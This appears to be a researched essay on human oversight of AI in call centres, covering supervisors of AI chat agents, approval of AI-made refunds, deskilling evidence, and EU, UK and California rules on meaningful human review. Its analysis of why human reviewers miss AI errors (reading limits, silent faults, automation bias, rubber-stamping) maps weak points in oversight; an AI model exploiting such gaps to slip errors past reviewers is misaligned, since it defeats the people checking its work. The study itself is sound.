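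Workers had little financial reason to step in, because taking over one of these chats meant more work for the same pay as letting the AI agent finish it. The quality bonus seems to have applied only to chats outside the AI agent's remit.

Workers used some of the time they saved to look after their other customers. They switched away from those chats less often, and the customers' ratings rose by 0.09 points. But this left them less time to watch the AI agent's chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that full-time supervisors might notice frustration sooner, but warn that they could lose touch with ordinary customer problems and would spend their days with people the AI had already annoyed.

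The experiment can't show what happens when one worker watches many AI agents, because workers had about three chats open at once and usually handled most of them themselves. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarises studies of other kinds of work in which oversight got worse when one operator had to monitor several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure or in cluttered conditions.

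Reading speed alone limits how many errors a reviewer can catch. For example, a worker might watch five AI conversations that each produce a 60-word message every 30 seconds, or ten messages a minute in total. At 15 seconds per message, she can read four of the ten. If she catches 80 per cent of the errors in the messages she reads, her overall detection rate is 32 per cent, even if she never looks away. Software that picks out the risky messages could raise this rate considerably, but the worker would then depend on the software to recognise risk.

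### Approving what the AI has done

A worker who approves an AI agent's actions has a different difficulty, because the work arrives finished. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who used an AI agent to complete programming tasks. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in some it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in others it had a fault but passed the checks.

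Participants readily spotted the faulty code when a check failed. They often missed the silent faults, and were often highly confident when they did. Most did not simply click "accept". Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

Programmers can run code to test it, whereas a call-centre worker may have only a confirmation box. If an AI agent asks her to approve a £60 refund and the payment system reports an error, she will look into it. If the refund goes through but the customer was owed £80, nothing on the screen prompts her to check the amount. She may open the order, confirm that the name and product are right, and believe she has checked the refund.

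In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, Dissanayake and colleagues heard how people come to check the AI's work less. One said they examined it at first, but "once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless". Another said that finding a reference to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The researchers don't know how long such renewed attention lasts.

### When errors are rare

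An accurate AI rarely makes the errors that would keep its reviewer alert. A worker who approves 200 actions a day would meet 20 errors daily if a tenth of the actions were wrong. If one in 1,000 were wrong, she would meet about one a week, and if she missed it she might go two weeks without seeing a mistake. Each day without a visible error is also reasonable evidence that checking isn't worth the effort.

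She may be right about most of her work. Checking 1,000 actions at 90 seconds each takes 25 hours. That makes no sense if it finds only a single £60 mistake, but it could be worthwhile if the mistake would make someone lose their home. Companies have good reason to concentrate reviewers on high-stakes decisions. The Citizens Advice developers were considering this when they discussed letting experienced advisers approve low-risk answers. The danger is that the software could label an urgent problem as routine, and then nobody would review it.

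*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving reviewers between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI, and dividing long periods of supervision into shifts. It also suggests software that alerts a reviewer when her attention seems to be slipping. Its case for combining several of these measures is persuasive, because a reviewer whose attention has recovered after a rest may still miss an error if she never learned the rule it breaks. A call centre could test each measure by planting the same kinds of error before and after introducing it, and comparing how many its reviewers catch.

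## What happens to workers' skill

A worker who never learned the returns policy is unlikely to notice when a co-pilot misapplies it. Most call workers learn such rules by handling calls, and researchers disagree about whether workers keep learning once software does part of the work.

On the deskilling account, the co-pilot takes over diagnosing the customer's problem, so veterans get less practice, novices never get enough, and both gradually lose the ability to spot a wrong suggestion. On the learning account, workers pick up good practice from the co-pilot's answers, and automation removes the dull calls, leaving them the harder, more interesting ones.

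| | Deskilling account | Learning account |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Do well with the co-pilot but learn little | Pick up good practice sooner |
| Veterans | Get worse at diagnosis for lack of practice | Stay sharp by handling harder cases |
| When the co-pilot is unavailable | Workers do worse than similar colleagues who never had one | Workers do at least as well as similar colleagues who never had one |

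Better results among novices while they have the co-pilot are consistent with both accounts, so they can't show which is right. A better test is how novices perform without it, compared with similar workers who never had one. The comparison is needed because a novice will probably do better after six months than in her first week even if she has learned nothing from the software.

### When the co-pilot is unavailable

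The most relevant field evidence favours the learning account. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of technical-support workers, whose productivity rose with a co-pilot by 15 per cent on average and by up to 30 per cent among the less experienced. Workers who more often followed its suggestions learned faster, and this held even when the tool was unavailable.

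However, workers chose how often to follow the suggestions. Keen learners may have followed them more and would have improved quickly anyway. Productivity is also different from the ability to catch errors. A worker may remember that a remedy usually works but not know why. That would let her keep working during an outage, but it wouldn't help her notice when the remedy is wrong.

Studies of other tasks are less encouraging. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments in which 1,222 people did arithmetic or reading comprehension. Those who had AI help and then lost it performed worse and gave up more often than those who never had it. Losing a tool partway through may itself be discouraging, so some of the difference could reflect motivation rather than ability.

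Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task and then took a quiz on what they had learned. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. The assisted group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, which is the skill a reviewer needs most. The trial shows that people can finish a task with AI without learning much from it, but it covered only one task, so it doesn't show what happens over months of work.

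The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy. After Polish specialists who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies began using AI that flags precancerous growths, the share of examinations without the AI in which they found at least one growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists serious objections: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study covered only 19 doctors, and other measures, such as the number of growths found per examination, did not fall significantly. The paper concludes that the field evidence for deskilling is thin.

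None of these studies followed call workers for years, and Alibaba's experiment lasted four weeks, so the decline in quality among its best performers is weak evidence that they lost skill. The Indian workers who found their jobs less challenging described getting less practice at diagnosis, which is a plausible cause of skill loss but does not show that any occurred.

What workers learn may depend on what the co-pilot displays. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites an experiment in which high school students solved more problems with an unrestricted AI tutor, but scored below their classmates once they lost access to it. A version with more structured help partly avoided this harm. In the refund call, a novice could learn the rule she needs to catch the error from "Check the delivery date, because the 30 days run from delivery", but would learn almost nothing from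 "decline, out of time".

### Harder calls and a longer average

A chatbot can affect workers' skill even if they never use a co-pilot, because it changes which calls reach them. Whitehead (2026) reports in *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* that AI is taking over routine work in South Africa's outsourcing industry and leaving people with harder problems that take longer.

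When a chatbot takes over simple calls, workers' average handle time rises even if every worker is as fast as before. Suppose a call centre receives 100 calls, of which 60 are simple and take 4 minutes each, and 40 are hard and take 9. The average is 6 minutes. If a chatbot takes over 50 of the simple calls, the average for the calls left to workers rises to 8 minutes.

| Invented example | Before the chatbot | After the chatbot |
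|---|---|---|
| Simple calls, 4 minutes each | 60 | 10 |
| Hard calls, 9 minutes each | 40 | 40 |
| Total working time | 600 minutes | 400 minutes |
| Average handle time | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |

The average call time rises by a third, so a manager who keeps the old six-minute target will conclude that everyone has slowed down. Workers could meet the target only by rushing the hard calls, where checking a suggestion is most likely to matter.

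The company may also cut too many jobs. It has half as many calls as before but needs two-thirds as much working time, so if it halves its staff it will have 300 minutes of labour for 400 minutes of work.

Hard calls now fill 90 per cent of working time, up from 60 per cent. Some veterans will enjoy this, and others will miss the easy calls that gave them a rest. Novices lose their easiest practice, since only a fifth of their calls are simple.

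A telemarketing experiment by Jia and colleagues, which *AI and jobs* also reviews, found that skilled salespeople coped much better with harder work than less skilled ones did. The company randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 salespeople, with or without a chatbot that made the first approach and filtered out people who weren't interested. With the chatbot, the skilled salespeople worked as fast as before or faster, and reported more motivation and satisfaction. The less skilled took longer over the difficult customers who remained, and reported stress and lower morale.

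The learning account therefore seems to describe skilled workers in that experiment fairly well. It fits less skilled workers poorly, although they gain the most from a co-pilot during a conversation. A company that introduces both a chatbot and a co-pilot may make a novice's calls harder while helping her to answer them, so her skill could improve or decline overall.

### Callers who arrive angry

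Some callers are also angry by the time they reach a person. For *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and the Quest for Sociological and Political Imagination*, Oder (2023) interviewed 11 call workers and three works council members at a call centre in Vienna. The workers already did a great deal of emotional labour (managing one's feelings as part of a paid job), and they said faulty automation added to it.

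One worker gave the example of a caller who says "six" but ends up in the wrong department because the automated phone menu registers another number. He was annoyed before he rang, and he has since heard repeated messages that his answers weren't understood. The worker has to calm him down before she can start on his problem. The same interviewee said that correcting an automated tool could take more time than the tool had saved.

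Workers were proud of resolving conflicts with customers, and named social skill as their advantage over software. Automation may give them more practice at calming people, but this skill doesn't help them spot a wrong delivery date. They may also have less attention for the co-pilot while a customer is shouting.

Oder and Béland (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, emotional labor, and the quest for sociological and political imagination*, suggest that emotional labour also makes it harder for workers to connect their own troubles with AI's wider effect on jobs, or to see those troubles as political. A simpler explanation for the workers' lack of alarm is that they had seen the tools fail every day and, when Oder interviewed them in March 2023, had some reason to doubt that such tools would replace them.

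The article blames "flawed generative AI tools", but most of the examples in Oder's thesis concern phone menus and ordinary chatbots. The works council recruited the first participants, and nobody measured emotional labour before and after the tools arrived. The interviews are good evidence of how workers end up dealing with the failures of bad automation, but they provide little evidence about co-pilots.

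Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports similar results from a survey of 168 call workers, conducted by the research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions between September and November 2025. Of the respondents, 63.1 per cent had received complaints caused by AI systems, and 60.8 per cent said their conditions had worsened. The average number of complaints rose by 18 per cent, from 8.55 a day before AI to 10.08 afterwards. Work outside calls also increased, and one worker described spending an extra hour on it after each shift.

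Only 1.5 per cent reported any consultation between management and labour before employers introduced AI. This figure probably excludes the surveyed workers whose call centres had no AI, since two of all 168 respondents would be 1.2 per cent and three would be 1.8. It may represent just one or two people.

The federation has an interest in showing that AI harms workers, and 168 people are too few to describe a national industry. Respondents may also have misremembered how many complaints they used to get. But the institute separately surveyed 706 customers who had used call centres' AI systems, and found that 54.2 per cent were dissatisfied and 18 per cent were satisfied. This makes the workers' reports of angry callers more plausible.

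Experienced workers might have warned companies about some of these problems. In Asia Business Daily's *Meeting Three 8-10 Year Veteran Call Center Agents in Daejeon*, bank call workers said that complaints a person could have settled often became "angry calls" after AI handled them. A worker quoted in The Korea Times said the results would have been different if her company had consulted people who knew its customers. Sean O'Brady said in an interview with the DeGroote School of Business that managers are unlikely to hear about a tool's faults in workplaces where staff have no protection and are afraid to speak.

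Skilled workers may also stop using their skill when a conversation seems hopeless. In Alibaba's August 2024 experiment, workers put less effort into chats that software had handed over because the customer was already frustrated, although they showed as much empathy as in other handovers. These chats lasted at least 40 per cent longer than similar ones handled by people throughout. Wang and colleagues link the reduced effort to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they have come to expect that effort makes no difference. An earlier handover might help these workers, but a refresher course would do little.

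### How much AI agents handle alone

These changes in workers' calls depend on how many calls AI agents finish by themselves. At Alibaba in August 2024, the AI agent finished roughly 2 per cent of the chats assigned to workers who had it. Those chats exclude customers an older chatbot had already dealt with, and AI agents have become far more capable since then.

Some large companies were still cautious two years later. Virgin Media O2, a British telecommunications company, announced in September 2026 that it was gradually introducing an AI agent for selected broadband faults. EconoTimes' *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls* (2026) reports that these faults account for a small share of the company's calls, and that customers can still reach a person.

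Job cuts give another indication, though a rough one. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) describes a survey of 275 customer service leaders by the research company Gartner. Only 21 per cent said their organisations had reduced staff because of AI, and those organisations had cut 16.7 per cent of the workforce on average. If all the organisations were the same size and the rest cut no staff, this would amount to about 3.5 per cent of jobs.

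AI may handle a larger share of calls than this suggests, because a company can move staff to other work or take on more customers without hiring. The cuts may also be concentrated in a few countries. Moneycontrol Hindi's *कॉल सेंटर वर्कर्स की जगह ले रहा AI* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, says that Microsoft, Uber and other large companies are turning to AI for customer service, and that India and the Philippines could be the most affected.

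### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used examples from industrial plants and aircraft to show how automation can erode human skill. She argued that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators, who must also watch the system and take over when it fails. Handling a failing plant takes unusual skill, but skills fade without use, and a new operator may never have acquired them.

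Bainbridge's argument is a rather poor fit for veterans whose employer has only a chatbot. Her worst case is a system that almost never fails, because its operators get hardly any practice. She accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms gain plenty of experience from their normal work. A call worker who spends 90 per cent of her time on hard calls is in a similar position and may become better at them.

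That changes if a co-pilot diagnoses the hard calls too. Bainbridge wrote that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. An employer does much the same if it penalises call workers for leaving the script and then describes them as the safeguard against the co-pilot's errors.

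Bainbridge's argument fits novices best. She worried that the operators of her day were relying on skills from earlier manual work, which later generations wouldn't have. A call centre can have the same problem if its veterans learned to diagnose faults before the co-pilot arrived and its recruits did not. She also said that useful knowledge develops only through practice and feedback. Call workers get less feedback than plant operators, who can often see a process go wrong. A customer who is wrongly refused may hang up, and the worker may never find out about the mistake.

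Bainbridge also foresaw that people need time to understand a situation before they take over from automation. Plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A worker who takes over a chat from an AI agent has to understand the problem, what the AI has already promised and why the customer is upset, while the customer waits for a reply. Experience helps, but she still needs time to read the conversation.

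### What it costs to keep workers in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. A call centre could switch off the co-pilot for a few suitable calls a day, or have workers write down their own diagnosis before they see the co-pilot's suggestion. Singh and colleagues note that some organisations already use such measures, including a minimum number of cases that workers must handle before they get access to AI.

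Customers may get worse answers while workers practise handling calls without the co-pilot. Suppose a worker is right on 90 per cent of calls with the co-pilot. If she practises on five calls in every 100, she is right on 80 per cent of unaided calls, but this would fall to 60 per cent without practice. The five practice calls produce, on average, half a correct answer fewer than they would with the co-pilot (5 × 0.1). If the co-pilot is down for one call in every 100, the practice adds only a fifth of a correct answer on average (1 × 0.2).

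Practice is more than worthwhile if it helps the worker catch just one more of the roughly ten wrong answers the co-pilot gives per 100 calls while it is working. A company that considers only outages would overlook this benefit and therefore skip the practice.

Singh and colleagues modelled a similar choice mathematically. In their model, a company weighs the output it loses today by keeping workers involved against the skill it will need when the AI fails. If workers can't change employers, the company involves the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn. If workers can leave and care strongly about what a job teaches them, the company may focus on involving more skilled workers instead, to attract and keep them.

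If workers can leave but give little thought to what a job teaches them, the company invests less in their skill than it would if they had to stay. This could be common in call centres with high turnover. The Glasgow sales centre that lost 40 per cent of its staff a year would have had little reason to teach diagnosis to people who would soon use it for another employer.

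## What the law counts as human oversight, and who answers for mistakes

A retailer with a co-pilot can say that a person decides every refund and that a manager approves every call score, but these claims have very different legal weight. Rules on human review in Europe, Britain and California cover the score because it can lead to a worker's dismissal, but few of them cover the advice a caller gets about a product such as headphones.

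| Rule | Co-pilot advising on a refund | Software scoring a worker |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, oversight duties | Usually don't apply | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, ban on emotion recognition | Allows tracking of the caller's voice | Forbids tracking of the worker's voice |
| EU and UK data protection law on automated decisions | Applies only if the refusal is significant and nobody really reviews it | Likely to apply to an unreviewed dismissal, less likely to a coaching session |
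| California's SB 947 | Doesn't apply | Applies to discipline and dismissal from 1 July 2027 |

### The score and the suggestion under the AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk either because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III. The list includes AI intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers, or to make decisions about promoting or dismissing them. Automated call scoring fits this description almost exactly. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, as software that grades a worker's performance does.

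An ordinary customer-service co-pilot isn't on the list, and it is unlikely to count as a safety component either. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, software that serves only to assist users or make a service more efficient has no safety function.

This division makes some sense, because a wrong refusal costs the customer £60, while a run of wrong scores could get the worker dismissed. But the risk class depends on what the software is for, not how many people it affects. A co-pilot that wrongly refused £60 to each of 10,000 customers, £600,000 in total, would still not be high-risk.

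The subject of the call can affect whether a co-pilot is high-risk. Annex III also lists AI used to assess creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, determine eligibility for essential public benefits or classify emergency calls. A co-pilot that helped a lender's call worker decide on a loan could therefore be high-risk, even if its screen looked just like the retailer's.

A co-pilot can also become high-risk after the company has bought it. If managers start to grade workers on how often they use its suggestions, the software is being used to evaluate workers. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the developer's duties as well as its own. The sales assistant that Monod and colleagues studied similarly shifted from supporting workers to monitoring them.

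Two articles describe the oversight that high-risk systems need. Article 14 concerns the developer, which must design the software so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely.

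Article 26 requires the company that uses the software to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system.

In the refund example, the developer would have to give the manager some way to understand how the software arrived at 62, and the employer would have to choose a manager who could follow the explanation and change the score. A manager who knew as little about the algorithm as many managers in British call centres do would not meet that requirement.

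Together the articles cover three of the six tests for oversight: skill, authority and, in part, evidence. They don't mention time or penalties, though a court might decide that a manager with 900 failed calls to listen to lacks the necessary support. Their treatment of automation bias is weaker still, because Article 14 requires only that people can stay aware of it. Awareness is a poor defence, since the doctors misled by errors planted in ChatGPT's output had all taken a 20-hour course on AI.

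None of these duties binds employers yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to the industry federation Leaseurope, and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the postponement covers AI used in employment and took effect on 27 July 2026. The original Act also exempted high-risk systems already in use on the start date, unless their design later changed significantly. Employers might therefore see an advantage in installing call scoring before December 2027.

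The same amendment relaxed a duty that does cover ordinary co-pilots. Companies used to have to do their best to ensure that staff who worked with AI knew enough about it. Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. A retailer could probably comply by running a short course, even if its workers still couldn't spot a wrong delivery date afterwards.

### Emotion in a voice and in a transcript

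Article 5 of the AI Act already restricts call scoring. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the ban, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning.

Call centres are one of the standard examples used to explain the ban on emotion recognition at work. A call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track whether its workers are angry, and *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, repeats this for German companies. A call centre may, however, use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions, according to the law firm CMS's summary of the guidelines. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in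 the Workplace* makes the same distinction. The ban protects workers from recruitment to dismissal, but it does not cover callers.

Annex III lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. A co-pilot that labels the caller's mood from his voice, as the Chinese power company's did, would therefore need human oversight under the Act from December 2027, but would not need it without the mood label.

A recorded call contains both the caller's voice and the worker's, so software that rates "the mood of the conversation" from sound would have to exclude the worker's voice. A European employer should be able to show that it does.

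The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data. Lewis Silkin (2025), another law firm, lists the Commission's examples of such data, which include facial expressions, posture and a person's way of typing. CMS reports that inferring emotion from written text is outside the ban. Suppose a worker says "I do apologise for that" in a flat voice. The Act forbids software that marks her down for the flatness of her voice, but allows software that transcribes the sentence and awards 20 points for an apology in the text.

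Scoring empathy from a transcript instead of sound may be fairer to some workers. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, quotes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente and whose hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. A transcript would not record her hoarseness. But a company that switched from sound to text to comply with the ban could keep grading empathy on every call, and its workers would have the same reason to recite condolences.

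The guidelines also allow emotion recognition for training workers, according to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, as long as the results don't reach human resources staff. A worker could then learn that she sounds impatient without the finding affecting her pay, but she would have to trust her employer to use the results only for training.

### When the score is the decision

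European data protection law predates the AI Act and already applies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, they can usually give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

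An employer could have a manager click "approve" on each dismissal and argue that a person had decided, so the decision was not "solely" automated. In December 2023, the Court of Justice made this argument harder to win in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

SCHUFA had calculated a score for a person who then failed to get a loan. It argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into a contract. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender often couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

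Outsourced call centres can have the same gap. Suppose a bank's software scores a contractor's workers, and the contractor dismisses anyone who averages below 70. The contractor can't explain the score behind the dismissal, and the bank, which can, says it dismissed nobody. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the bank's score could itself count as the decision. The situation is less like SCHUFA when one employer both runs the software and acts on the score, but then the worker at least knows whom to ask.

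The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. This doesn't prove that reviewers were rubber-stamping the scores, but whether they were may matter less under Article 22. If almost everyone with a low score loses the loan or the job, the score has a decisive effect on them, and they need a way to challenge it even if the reviewer was careful.

In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers Uber had removed from its app over alleged fraud, and examined what part human reviewers had played. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

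A dismissal is clearly significant enough for Article 22, a coaching session probably isn't, and losing £80 of bonus pay is somewhere in between. Many small consequences of scoring may therefore fall outside the article, even though together they shape how a worker talks all day.

Article 22 can apply to the caller too, while the AI Act's oversight duties usually don't. If a call worker had to read out every refusal the co-pilot drafted, the refusals would in substance be automated, and a caller could argue that one had denied him a legal right. It is doubtful that a court would consider £60 significant, but it would be much easier to persuade if the automated decision were to cut off someone's electricity.

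Article 16 of the GDPR gives people a more modest right, to have inaccurate data about them corrected, which may help the customer more. If the record wrongly says the headphones arrived on 5 March, he can ask the retailer to change it to 9 March, so that the next worker sees the right date.

### What the Information Commissioner found

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Most such decisions are now lawful if the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets her comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it.

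The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in Britain, explains in *Meaningful human involvement* that a person's involvement counts only if they can influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the software's result without considering whether it was appropriate is not meaningfully involved.

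The ICO examined employers that used automated tools to score job applicants. Most believed the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose the candidates. The ICO concluded that in practice the employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

In one case study, a manager could see each applicant's answers and a rating of red, amber or green. She had been trained to review every applicant, but she concentrated on the green ones, looked at some of the amber ones, and glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. Although she clicked the button to reject the red applicants and could have opened the evidence with one click, the ICO classed those rejections as solely automated.

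A single process can therefore contain both kinds of decision, since only the successful applicants got a human judgment. In a call centre, the neglected cases may instead be the high scores, because workers don't appeal against those. The same principle still applies, because a manager who listens carefully to ten appeals has not reviewed the other 890 failed calls.

The ICO does not accept human design of a scoring system as a substitute for human involvement in individual decisions, though employers sometimes cite it. Designers do their work long before a decision is made and can't change a particular result. Under that reasoning, a manager who decided last year that a voucher offer should be worth 20 points had no meaningful part in yesterday's score of 62.

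The ICO found this pattern in recruitment but didn't publish a rate of rubber-stamping. It does cite a survey of 1,000 human resources and recruitment professionals, by a company that sells background checks, in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely. A manager who reviews call scores knows her workers and may care about keeping them, which should make her more attentive than a recruiter assessing strangers, but she also has far more scores to get through.

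Pannini and Benassi argue that Britain needs stricter legal requirements for meaningful human oversight, and contrast its lack of AI-specific legislation with the EU's AI Act. The contrast is fair for duties on software developers, since data protection law imposes few. But British workers already have rights over significant decisions that no person has properly reviewed, while the EU's new oversight duties are still a year away. British workers mostly lack a way to find out when nobody listened to the call behind a decision.

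### California's laws of September 2026

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had demanded. The most important for call scoring is SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which applies from 1 July 2027. The text on GovBuddy, a site that tracks California legislation, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone (*SB 947*, 2026). It defines such systems to include software that produces a score to assist a human decision.

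If an employer relies "primarily" on the score, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the score or other evidence, such as personnel files, work products or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the score, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. The employer must also give the worker a written notice that names someone to contact, and the worker can ask for a description of their own data.

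The safeguard is weak because the reviewer may use the same data as the software. She could corroborate the refund call's score of 62 from the recording without opening the courier's record. The law also doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of the worker's manager. For the worker with 288 genuine errors, a reviewer could corroborate every one without asking how many the worker's colleagues had made. A reviewer more willing to object could call such a list misleading, and the law would then stop the employer from using it.

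The law does more to help workers with proof. Once a worker shows that her employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to show either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps workers who can't see how the software works. The employer also can't legally retaliate against a worker for using these rights.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is less than the cost of a proper review. Listening to 288 six-minute calls takes nearly 29 hours, or about $1,150 of a manager's time at $40 an hour. An employer that skipped the review would also risk a lawsuit for damages and the worker's legal fees, which probably matters more than the penalty. Unions can waive the law in a collective agreement only if the agreement provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

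Newsom vetoed a broader version of SB 947 in 2025. HR Dive reports that it would have required employers to give notice before using such systems, and that he objected to notices for "even the most innocuous tools". He also feared losing a way to reward high performers. SB 947 requires notice only after a decision, and it doesn't mention bonuses. It may therefore not help a worker who loses pay every month because of an unexplained score, unless the loss counts as discipline.

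On the day he signed the other bills, Newsom vetoed the one that would have helped Kaiser's nurses. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), it would have barred employers from retaliating against people who care directly for patients "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on" software that supports clinical decisions. An employer could not have used a company policy against overrides to justify punishing a nurse.

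The California Hospital Association and its allies argued that AB 2575 would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override software without review or supervision, and that patients could suffer. That is a real danger, because nurses can be wrong too. But the final text still required workers to meet the normal standard of care, and it would have allowed an employer to discipline a nurse for giving bad advice, though not simply for disagreeing with the software.

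Newsom did sign a milder law on the same subject. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), clinics, hospitals and doctors' practices must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed staff can still exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. The section on clinical software does not prohibit retaliation. It also doesn't mention telephone advice lines, so Kaiser's nurses may first have to show that it covers them. A nurse who is marked down for overriding the AI could argue that her employer has not taken reasonable steps, but AB 2575 would have let her complain directly to the state's Labor Commissioner.

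AB 1979 does set one firm rule about who can be the human in the loop. Those organisations may not use AI to guide unlicensed staff through clinical work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. A clinic therefore can't replace its advice nurses with call workers who read out an AI's medical advice. Few rules on human review make skill a condition of the job, as this one does.

### The nearest person

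Rules like these assume that a human reviewer protects someone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the nearest human operator can instead take the blame when a complex system fails, even though she had limited control over it. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

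Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve had closed, and much of the early blame fell on them. Elish also examined the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and pilots with little recent practice flying by hand at high altitude had to take over within seconds.

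Elish doesn't deny that the operators and pilots made mistakes, but she argues that an explanation that covers only the last person to touch the controls leaves out the people who designed the panel, the training and the division of work. A few famous accidents can't show how often this happens. Still, the call worker who reads out a wrong refusal is in a similar position to the plant operators, since nothing on her screen suggests that the delivery date is wrong.

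In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that restricted solely automated decisions, or required that staff keep discretion or that human involvement be meaningful. He compared them with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require.

Green argued that such policies can then do harm. Officials can buy a faulty or controversial system and defend it by saying that a person checks every result. The policy makes the system look legitimate without making it safer, and it moves responsibility from the agency and the vendor to front-line staff. The Polish job-centre advisers, whose power to override their algorithm was mostly formal, fit the argument well.

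He would require an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Under the same rule, a call centre would have to plant errors and publish the share its workers catch before telling anyone that they check the AI. A private retailer doesn't answer to voters, so a regulator or a works council would have to review its plan.

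The policies Green examined concerned governments, whose algorithms affect people's liberty and income. His case against relying on human review is weaker where people have a real alternative. It also leaves a problem for workers, because someone who faces dismissal next week over a score can't wait for a better institution, and a flawed review may still save her job.

### Designing the human's job

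Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price are more hopeful in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They agree that adding a person to an automated system often fails, but they blame this partly on lawmakers who treat the human and the machine as separate parts and assume that combining them will give the strengths of both. They argue that the law should regulate the whole arrangement, because a combined system has faults of its own, such as hurried handovers and fading skills.

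They also distinguish nine roles for the person. These include correcting errors, keeping the system running when the software fails, treating people with dignity, slowing a process down, taking responsibility, helping people deal with the software, and simply keeping a job in human hands. A person can do well in one role and badly in another. A call worker who calms a bereaved customer, for example, treats him with dignity even if she has never caught a wrong answer.

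Another Californian law, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, requires large businesses to give customers timely access to a person during business hours, according to the CWA. The union expects the law to protect its members' jobs and to help customers whose problems are too complex for automated systems. Having a person answer the phone is enough to keep people employed, but how much the law helps customers will depend on how much discretion employers give that person to change the system's answer.

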